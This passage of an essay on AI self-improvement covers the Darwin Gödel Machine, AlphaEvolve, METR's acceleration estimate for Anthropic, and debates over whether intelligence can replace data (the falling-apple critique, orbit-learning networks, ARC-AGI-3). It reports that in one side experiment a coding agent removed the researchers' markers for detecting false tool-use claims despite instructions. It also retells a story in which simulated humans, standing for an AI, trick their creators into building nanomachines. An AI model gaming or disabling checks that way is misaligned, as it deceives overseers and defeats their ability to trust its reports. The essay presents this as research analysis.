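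Removing information about the system from its training data would be difficult too. Another commenter had worked at a company that stripped personal details from customer records to meet a legal standard, then found that the company could still narrow each record down to about three people. An oracle that had cured cancer would also get wide news coverage, which could end up in its training data. The proposal accepts that the system would learn about itself from such data, as it learns about anything else, and might even read its own source code.

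The closest thing to such a system today is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Such models can't reliably detect when researchers have tampered with their activations, which fits the proposal. But according to Anthropic, they already have the internal patterns that finished models use to report what they are thinking about, and their training data contains a lot about AI.

Even without a self-model, a system could help improve itself. People could show it a description of its own design and ask how scientists might improve that type of machine. The system could suggest improvements without knowing that they applied to itself, and its designers would decide whether to use them.

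## Whether AI systems are improving AI systems

AI systems already help improve AI, but this doesn't by itself support premise 4. A system might work out from its own description that a change will help, or it might try many changes and keep the ones that score well. The second method requires little self-understanding, so it matters which method produced each gain.

### A coding agent that edits itself

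Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proof requirement with a test. They argue that proof is impossible in practice, because even a change that looks certain to help may not. For example, a testing tool designed for one setup might confuse a coding agent working in another.

The system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code. The model is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its weights never change. The Python code gives Claude its instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system rewrites only this code. Each round has five steps:

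1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks, and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which makes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks from the benchmark. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents get a further 140.
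5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tasks require changes to existing Python projects, while Polyglot tasks, which span several languages, mostly require new code. On Polyglot, OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks, but Claude still made the edits. The table also shows how the best agents did with other models and on the benchmark they had not practised on.

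| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The improvements carried over well to other models and tasks in most cases. But picking the best of many noisy scores favours lucky agents. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run and 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both.

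According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. That exposure can't easily explain the gap between two agents that run on the same model, since both could benefit from it.

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by removing them one at a time. In one version, the starting agent made all the edits, so later agents could not use their improved skills to edit themselves. Scores rose at first and then levelled off. Another version had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, so one bad edit made every later improvement harder. In the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

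The first comparison is evidence of self-improvement, because agents that had become better at coding also became better at editing themselves. They also used some self-knowledge, since each parent read its own code and logs before proposing a change. This makes the search far more efficient than making random changes, as in Thompson's tone detector. But the agents could not tell which proposals would work without testing them on the benchmark.

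The system did not outrun its designers either. Its best ideas, which any programmer can understand, included viewing a file by line numbers, making several attempts at a task and asking another model to choose the best attempt. Its best agent on SWE-bench did about as well as the leading open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best closed ones. People also kept the benchmark, the rules for the archive and the model's weights fixed.

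An agent can raise its benchmark score without getting better at the task. Sakana AI, the Japanese company where several of the researchers worked, described a side experiment in which the system was supposed to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. In some cases an agent instead removed the markers the researchers used to detect false claims, although they had told it not to.

### Later versions

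The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent by the scores of its descendants, because a high-scoring agent may have poor offspring. Suppose agent A scores 45% and its offspring average 35%, while agent B scores 40% and its offspring average 48%. B is the better agent to build on. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the machine's makers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of every agent's descendants could simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that value by producing some descendants and testing them.

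Another successor, the Mendel Gödel Machine, tries to improve the diagnosis. An agent that looks at a single failure can't easily tell whether it has a general weakness or the task was odd, so *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also lets it compare its work on several tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with another agent's. This is closer to self-understanding than the original design, though the evidence still comes from watching the agent work. Hyperagents takes a different approach and makes the procedure for changing the agent editable too, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains. Dream-RSI leaves the coding agent unchanged and improves the way it explores, using simulations built from records of past discoveries, according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*.

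Reported scores have risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 78.3% for a later system on a set of the same name. But the two systems use different language models, so the higher score could come from the model rather than from a better way of improving the agent. The paper also mentions AIDE², a system that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding the evaluation makes it harder for a system to raise its score without improving its work.

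### AlphaEvolve and Google's computers

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve looks for better programs for tasks people give it. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, it keeps a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. Users also describe the problem and provide a starting program, typically a naive one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

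Some of the tasks came from Google's own AI development. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported these results:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.
- A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one of the core routines in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.
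- Changes to FlashAttention, a routine that transformers use to relate words to one another, made it up to 32.5% faster.
- A change to a circuit for a forthcoming Google AI chip removed unnecessary bits, although software used later in the design process would have found the same saving.

A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. Since this cut the total training time by only 1%, the routine must have accounted for only about a twentieth of it. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%.

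AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so Gemini has helped make the training of its successors cheaper. This self-improvement required no self-understanding, because AlphaEvolve would have worked the same way on a routine from a weather-forecasting program. It also found consequences of the hardware and code that Google's engineers had missed, as premise 3 predicts, and the engineers could then read and use the new code.

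### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Individual savings like these don't show how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the overall speedup at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but let METR use its models for free.

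METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR settled on a figure of about two for well-specified tasks and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

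The estimate draws on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that the explanation is not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models themselves (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

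Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so the public evidence that work sped up is stronger than the evidence that AI was the main cause.

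Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the earlier pace of progress. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version stated this with less confidence, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the threshold, but agrees that their catastrophic risks were low. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

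### How much help a doubling would take

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress, and training compute keeps growing as before. Algorithmic progress then has to triple for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and experiment compute stays the same, tripling the pace takes nine times (3²) as much work.

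Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, given the uncertainties. The figure then has to keep rising, because people find the easiest ideas first and later ones take longer to find. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff have informally reported. However, people can misjudge how much a tool helps them, and every step of the calculation uses a simple model.

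### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development, though some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

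Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI systems helping to build their successors had been a major factor in the recent gains. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, AI now helps with tasks such as designing architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

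Both accounts can be true, because Kavukcuoglu was talking about what caused the gains, while the October report was about whether they were coming faster. Suppose this year's improvements take 50% more work to find than last year's, and AI lets researchers do 50% more work. Progress then continues at the old pace, and an index shows no acceleration, although without AI the pace would have fallen by a third. A quicker release schedule is also weak evidence of faster progress, because the four models partly offer different trade-offs between speed and depth.

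The contrast with Anthropic is harder to interpret because the two companies use different indexes and may use AI to different degrees. Google also assessed itself, whereas an outside group assessed Anthropic but could not publish its best evidence. The figures don't show which company is getting more help from its models, and won't until someone applies the same measure to both.

### Tests, computing power and people

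All of these gains come from work that a computer can score. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmarks, AlphaEvolve relies on evaluators, and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. Lorica cautions that it's unclear how far such evidence applies to more complex work. An AI system might get much better at passing tests without getting much better at deciding which research is worth doing, or at noticing that a test measures the wrong thing.

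Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, so speeding it up raises overall productivity by a smaller factor. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If an engineer who spent half the week writing code could now write it eight times as fast, the same work would take 56% of a week, making the engineer about 1.8 times as productive.

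Computing power may be the tighter limit, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is the work of people and AI, and C is the computing power for research. With C fixed, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much work. If C doubles as well, the work only has to double. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more research computing as AI produced more ideas to test. On that assumption, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

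METR's point about training compute doesn't resolve this objection, because experiments use computing power too. But an incentive to buy more computing power is not evidence of how much Anthropic bought. Dividing the credit between AI and added computing power is also partly arbitrary. If AI supplies ideas that make extra computers worth buying, the progress requires both.

The best reply to the objections is that AI research is largely software. A new training method is code, the experiment runs on a computer, and the result is often a number, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. Biologists may have to wait for cells to grow, but an AI agent can write an experiment, start it and read the result entirely on a computer. An unusually large part of the work can therefore be done by trying many changes and keeping the ones that work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would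 prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

The reply is more convincing about labour than about computing power. AI can write more experiments at little cost, but someone still has to build the chips and power stations that run them. Better software gets more work out of each chip, as AlphaEvolve's savings show, and small experiments can replace large ones when their results carry over to large models. Otherwise, the only way to get the result is to train a large model.

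Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, extending the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. It compounds only if each improvement in AI brings more extra research than the next one requires. One observed doubling, with an uncertain cause, isn't enough to show whether this is happening.

None of this progress requires a model to inspect its own weights or report accurately on its own thinking. People and AI systems propose changes, test them and keep what works, much as they would for any other software. The designers can build on the results too, so the gains don't automatically put the system ahead of its designers. They may instead face the problem Wiener described, in which a machine finishes its work before anyone understands it. At ten times the old pace, people would have to review two working weeks' worth of changes each day to keep up.

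## Finding the rules from limited observation

An AI system that works on software can read the code and test a change within minutes. In other fields, people have to infer the rules from observation. Physicists have worked out many of nature's rules this way, but no one has a complete specification of a disease or an economy, so an AI system would have to infer the missing rules. Whether it could outrun people in these fields depends on how far intelligence can replace data.

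### A message in the stars

In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that intelligence can replace a great deal of data. In the story, the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand. One day, stars across the galaxy begin to change brightness, and the changes reach Earth in perfect sequence, one per second. Each star becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, which people read as 1s and 0s. The flickering stops after a month and a half, having delivered 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, about as much as a small photograph.

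The message is repetitive, which makes it readable. Each group of 32 bits resembles the next, and the pattern roughly repeats every 16,384 bits. This suggests a picture with 512 dots in each row and 32 bits for each dot. Physicists spend ten years on it, and two theories survive. Either the picture is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton like Rule 30.

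When a second picture arrives, its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like what the leading automata predict. The third picture shows how the movements speed up or slow down and forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little. To guard against theories that merely fit the data they came from, people show bright students only the first 32 rows of a picture and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

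The senders turn out to be rather dim beings outside the humans' universe, which is probably a simulation on one of the senders' computers. The humans think about 60 billion times as fast as the senders, and eventually trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. The humans stand for an AI system and the senders for its designers.

Yudkowsky argues that not even Einstein came close to using sensory data efficiently. He imagines a Bayesian superintelligence, which gives every hypothesis a probability and revises it by the rules of probability theory as data come in. He writes that with a webcam, it would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It would be directly considering the theory, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's.

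Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But 20 halvings are enough to single out one of a million equally likely hypotheses, and a single picture in the story has four million bits. He also accepts that a bit carries no information about anything unrelated to it, and his critics build on this condition.

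The humans in the story also get far more than three frames. They receive pictures for millennia and learn much of the senders' physics from the senders' research papers.

### What the webcam would miss

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the claim about the apple is wrong, or at least misleading.

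titotal grants that the first frames would be very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, patches near the middle of its image move further than patches near the edge. Some vanish round one side while new ones appear on the other. This suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up. After that the returns shrink quickly, because frame 21 mostly repeats what the first 20 showed. A better camera may not help either, since even a 400-megapixel photograph shows nothing with the lens cap on.

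The frames show that the apple accelerates, but not why. Newton's explanation is that masses attract each other. Here are some of the alternatives that titotal lists:

- The camera is on a spaceship that is accelerating steadily.
- The ground pulls on every object in the same way, whatever is beneath it.
- Objects have an unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground.
- Objects speed up by nature unless something stops them.

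Newton's explanation seems far-fetched compared with these, because it requires an object outside the picture that is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, with its centre millions of metres away. The spaceship explanation is especially hard to rule out, because Einstein built general relativity on the principle that no experiment in a small enough closed room can distinguish gravity from steady acceleration.

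A video of two falling apples would even seem to count against Newton, because both fall straight down and neither visibly moves towards the other. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, that would move each of them about a billionth of a metre, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre or two. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. (titotal's figure for the apples' acceleration is about ten times too low, but correcting it doesn't rescue the webcam.)

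In the 1790s, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a room. The measurement had to be deliberate, because it required lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the slightest draught.

Evidence that favours Einstein over Newton is harder still to find, because it comes from small effects that a falling apple doesn't show. Mercury's orbit turns by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, which astronomers noticed only after long and careful observation. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by about a two-thousandth of a degree, which they measured during an eclipse.

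titotal had also played a trick on the reader. The post's pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer graphics, and the software behind them used neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. A system that confidently deduced general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

### Two laws for one apple

Statisticians call a law *identifiable* from a set of observations if no rival law predicts the same observations. In practice, the predictions also have to differ by more than the measurement error. Take two laws for the acceleration of an apple y metres above the ground:

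Law A: acceleration = g

Law B: acceleration = g × (R / (R + y))²

Under Law A, gravity is equally strong at every height. Under Law B, which is Newton's, gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre. R is the Earth's radius, 6,371,000 metres, and g is 9.81 metres per second squared.

If someone drops the apple from 2 metres, it reaches the ground after 0.64 seconds under law A. Under law B, it is still about a thousandth of a millimetre above the ground at that moment. If a webcam's 1,080 rows of pixels cover the 2 metres, each row covers 1.9 millimetres, so the difference is less than a thousandth of a pixel. A newcomer to this world would also have to estimate g from the same video, and a slightly smaller g in law A would reduce the difference to less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre.

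More data can reduce random errors. If the measured position is off by about 1 millimetre at random in each fall, averaging N falls reduces the error to 1/√N millimetres, so a million falls would reduce it to a thousandth of a millimetre. But air resistance holds the apple back by roughly a centimetre in every fall, and averaging doesn't remove that. To correct for it that precisely, the observer would need a model of the air accurate to better than one part in ten thousand.

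With only three frames, the observer can't even test law A. The law leaves three numbers open: the apple's starting height, its starting speed and g. Whatever the three heights are, some choice of these numbers fits them exactly, so the fourth frame is the first that could contradict the law.

The Moon's motion distinguishes between the two laws. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple. If law A held everywhere, the Moon would accelerate towards the Earth at 9.81 metres per second squared. Law B predicts 9.81 / 60², or 0.0027. The Moon's distance and 27-day orbit imply an acceleration of 0.0027, which matches law B. Newton made this comparison himself, with far cruder measurements than a webcam's. He needed an observation for which the two laws predict very different results, and he could not have replaced it by thinking harder about the apple.

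### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A Bayesian reasoner compares two laws, given data D, by this formula:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [ P(A) / P(B) ] × [ P(D | A) / P(D | B) ]

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the data, and the second is how many times more probable the data are under law A than under law B. If both laws make the video equally probable, the second fraction is 1, so the result depends entirely on the starting odds, which usually favour simpler laws. In the formula Hibbard used, each extra binary digit in a program halves its starting probability.

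This favours the wrong law for the apple video. In the comments on the post, titotal points out that a programmer simulating a falling apple would just make its weight proportional to its mass, as in law A. If law B, which combines Newton's law with an unseen planet, takes 20 more binary digits to write down, law A starts out about a million times as probable. That ratio stays the same however many similar videos the reasoner watches.

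People also disagree about what counts as simple. A commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* suggested that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory. Einstein's equations fit on one line for anyone fluent in the geometry of curved space, and a law can be short to state even if it is hard to compute with. titotal replied that the line gets ugly when expanded. Einstein's theory was the simplest that also fitted the known facts about light and electromagnetism, and three frames of an apple don't contain those facts.

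Another commenter noted that a reasoner has to describe both the laws and the "bridge rules", which specify that there is a camera, an apple and a planet, and how these lead to the pixels it receives. The bridge rules are probably much longer than the laws, so the reasoner could choose a needlessly complicated law if it made the bridge rules a little shorter.

### Listing a law and confirming it

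titotal attacks a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. On titotal's reading, the superintelligence would give Newton's theory a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a fairly high one after a picture of an apple and a picture of grass. Yudkowsky wrote only that it would be considering general relativity. Listing a hypothesis takes mathematics, while confirming it takes data. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry that general relativity uses decades before Einstein needed it.

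This defence is good because a long list of hypotheses makes later data more useful. Suppose general relativity starts at odds of a billion to one against its rival, and each of three later observations is a thousand times as probable under general relativity as under the rival. Together they bring the odds to even. A reasoner that had never thought of the theory could not raise its probability, and might explain the observations in some other way, as nineteenth-century astronomers did when they blamed the oddity in Mercury's orbit on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan.

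A reasoner with a long list of hypotheses can also choose experiments that rule out many of them at once. If each test eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses, 20 tests reduce a million to one. Checking them one at a time could take almost a million tests.

But the list of candidate theories alone gives a system little power to act. General relativity would be one of countless theories that fit three frames equally well, and a plan that relied on the wrong one would probably fail. A commenter who defended Yudkowsky's general point declined to defend the claim about three frames.

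Other commenters argued that a real photograph contains much more than motion. Shadows show where the light comes from, and drops of water on the apple bend it. If the system could measure the spectrum of the light, it might learn something about atoms. titotal replied that a webcam records only how much light passes through a red, a green and a blue filter at each point. Many different spectra give the same three numbers, so the system couldn't identify the spectrum either.

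titotal concedes that no real AI system would be as starved of data as this one. Language models have read a great deal of physics, including general relativity. For them, the harder test is to find rules that nobody has told them.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would also go from orbits to the force behind them. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems it had not seen.

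To find out whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers gave it a small sample of the true forces on planets and trained it to predict the rest. This should be easy for a network that already works with forces, but it did badly. They then used a program that looks for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law says that the force F between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r is

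F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The program found a different formula in the network's answers for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law all five times, so the program was not the source of the errors.

Part of the task, finding a planet's mass, is impossible from orbits alone because a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same path round a much heavier sun. In the search for formulas, Vafa and colleagues dealt with this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. After that, only the distance changed within a system, but the network still failed.

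Something similar happened with Othello, a board game. Networks trained on records of games almost always chose legal moves. When a network had to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the board it produced still had the right set of legal moves. The network had learned enough about the board for the task it was trained on.

The researchers also ran a small test on three language models of the time, including OpenAI's o3. Each model saw a planet's path and 10 of 450 force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most results were poor, but they are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

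*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains why the orbit network had failed. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and it never learned this well. When the researchers used ordinary numbers instead and added some noise to the training data, what the network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, it encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly, because two successive positions give the planet's speed and direction, and predicting its motion with Newton's law requires no earlier positions.

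The network that fitted a curve to the orbit, as Kepler did, made the better predictions, because small errors in single positions matter less to a curve through a hundred points. Rewarding a system for predicting orbits therefore does not steer it towards Newton's law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues got a network to learn the law by imposing a restriction they knew would suit it, and they recognised the law inside the network because they knew what to look for.

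The two approaches would give different results if a second star passed close to the planets, because the planets would no longer move in ellipses. Someone who only watches undisturbed planets never sees this happen.

### Finding out by trying

An agent that can act can create cases that reveal the rules instead of waiting for them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark of 135 small computer games that the foundation wrote to measure how well agents do this. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or select a square. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win, so it has to find out by playing. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the agent can learn from earlier ones.

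The score for a level is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number that a fairly good human player needed on a first attempt. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. In the official tests, the foundation stops an agent after about five times the human number, so an agent can't work out the rules from an enormous amount of practice, as MuZero did.

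When the benchmark came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. Within eight months, one had a perfect score.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch | 0.5% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with notes it chose to keep | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with its earlier reasoning preserved | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra, with its earlier reasoning preserved | 100% |
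| December | Tufa Labs, winner of the public competition | 72.56% |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which also reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that the perfect score required the special set-up and also gives the result of the competition, where entries had to run offline.

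Memory made a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved once it could keep its past reasoning and condense long histories. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. This makes sense, since an agent that forgets which rules it has ruled out has to spend actions testing them again. For the same reason, the agents in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) test guesses with short runs of actions and keep files of confirmed and rejected rules. They scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics card.

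Such games are hard partly because a model must use the rules as well as find them. *DiG-bench* (2026) separates these two difficulties by testing models on text games both with the rules hidden and with a written copy of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every game but one when given the rules, so any failure in the other games without them would come from not finding the rules.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that AI systems can now work out unfamiliar rules from very little experience, at least in small worlds. But developers may have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that this can raise scores, and outsiders can't check whether it happened. A more basic limitation is that the foundation chose games whose rules people could discover, keeping a game only if at least two of ten people completed it on their first attempt. The games also wait for the player, and many let the player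 undo a move. In medicine, no one has checked beforehand that people can work out the relevant biology, and a doctor can't undo a dose.

### Misreading the evidence

An ARC-AGI-3 agent sees every square of its grid exactly, but a system that learns about the physical world through a camera first has to interpret the image. Errors in that step carry over into what it infers.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark from Google, tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. Given several tries at a question, the 18 models almost always got it right at least once. But they were much less consistent when the same question was repeated or slightly changed. The inconsistency was mostly in basic visual perception, where extra time to think helped only a little.

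That last result is relevant to whether intelligence can replace data. If a model miscounts the objects in a picture, further reasoning from the wrong count doesn't correct it. Small error rates also add up when a system has to read many images. Better training or a better camera could reduce such errors, but neither would let a system identify the two laws for the apple from its fall.

### When ideas outrun experiments

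AI can help researchers generate hypotheses faster without speeding up the experiments needed to test them. A trial of a new drug still takes as long as the patients take to respond, so untested hypotheses can pile up.

Greater intelligence can partly make up for this by choosing better experiments. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year, and one of them is usually right. If AI adds 20 more ideas a year, most of them will go untested. But if AI also helps the laboratory pick the ten most promising ideas, and three of those are right, discoveries triple with no extra experiments.

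Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. *ARC-AGI-3* made a similar claim in March, that models can automate a domain only if they have enough knowledge of it and it provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Later scores on the paper's own games are evidence against the knowledge requirement, because the designers had tried to make existing knowledge useless. The need for exact feedback remains unchallenged by these scores, since the games show clearly when a player has completed a level.

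Part of the apparent gap between AI progress on checkable tasks and on other tasks may come from measurement. Progress on checkable tasks is easy to see, while people disagree about whether a research plan or a policy has improved. We also have good reason to expect a real gap, because a system can practise a checkable task millions of times and learn from every result. The laws of nature are checkable in principle, but each check may require a telescope, a clinical trial or a particle accelerator.

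### Laws beyond anyone's concepts

So far, the true law has always been one that somebody could write down. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) asks whether some features of reality lie beyond the concepts people can form.

Wolpert thinks human intelligence is probably too limited to fully understand reality. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution should have given people little more intelligence than they needed to live as social omnivores in Africa. It would not have selected for abilities that are essential for a full understanding of reality but useless for survival. People can hold only about seven items in working memory, a limit that even simple computers surpass. Wolpert also suspects that mathematics shares the limits of human language, because people formulate it in language.

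He adds an argument he calls crude. As far as anyone can tell, none of the other species that have ever lived could fully understand physical reality. Laplace's rule of succession says that after n failures in n tries, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(n + 2). With billions of species, that gives people a chance of less than one in a billion. But the rule assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones, and people already differ from other species in having physics at all. Someone who made the same calculation before people existed would have predicted that no species would ever discover gravity.

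Under Bayes' rule, if a reasoner gives a law a probability of zero because it can't form the idea, no observation can raise that probability. The ideal reasoner in Yudkowsky's argument avoids this problem by considering every possible program. People can also write any program, given enough time and paper, so they can write down any law that a computer can simulate. But they might not recognise the right law among all the others, or might follow every line of it without understanding why it works.

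Nobody can give an example of a law that people can't conceive. An AI system could provide indirect evidence that such laws exist, if its predictions kept coming true and people still could not understand its explanations after years of study. Grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, which is evidence against such laws, although they may have learned only the part of its knowledge that people can understand. Wolpert also stresses that human abilities have grown since they evolved. Writing, mathematics and computers have extended what people can think about, and AI may extend it further.

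## Knowing the rules without knowing the state

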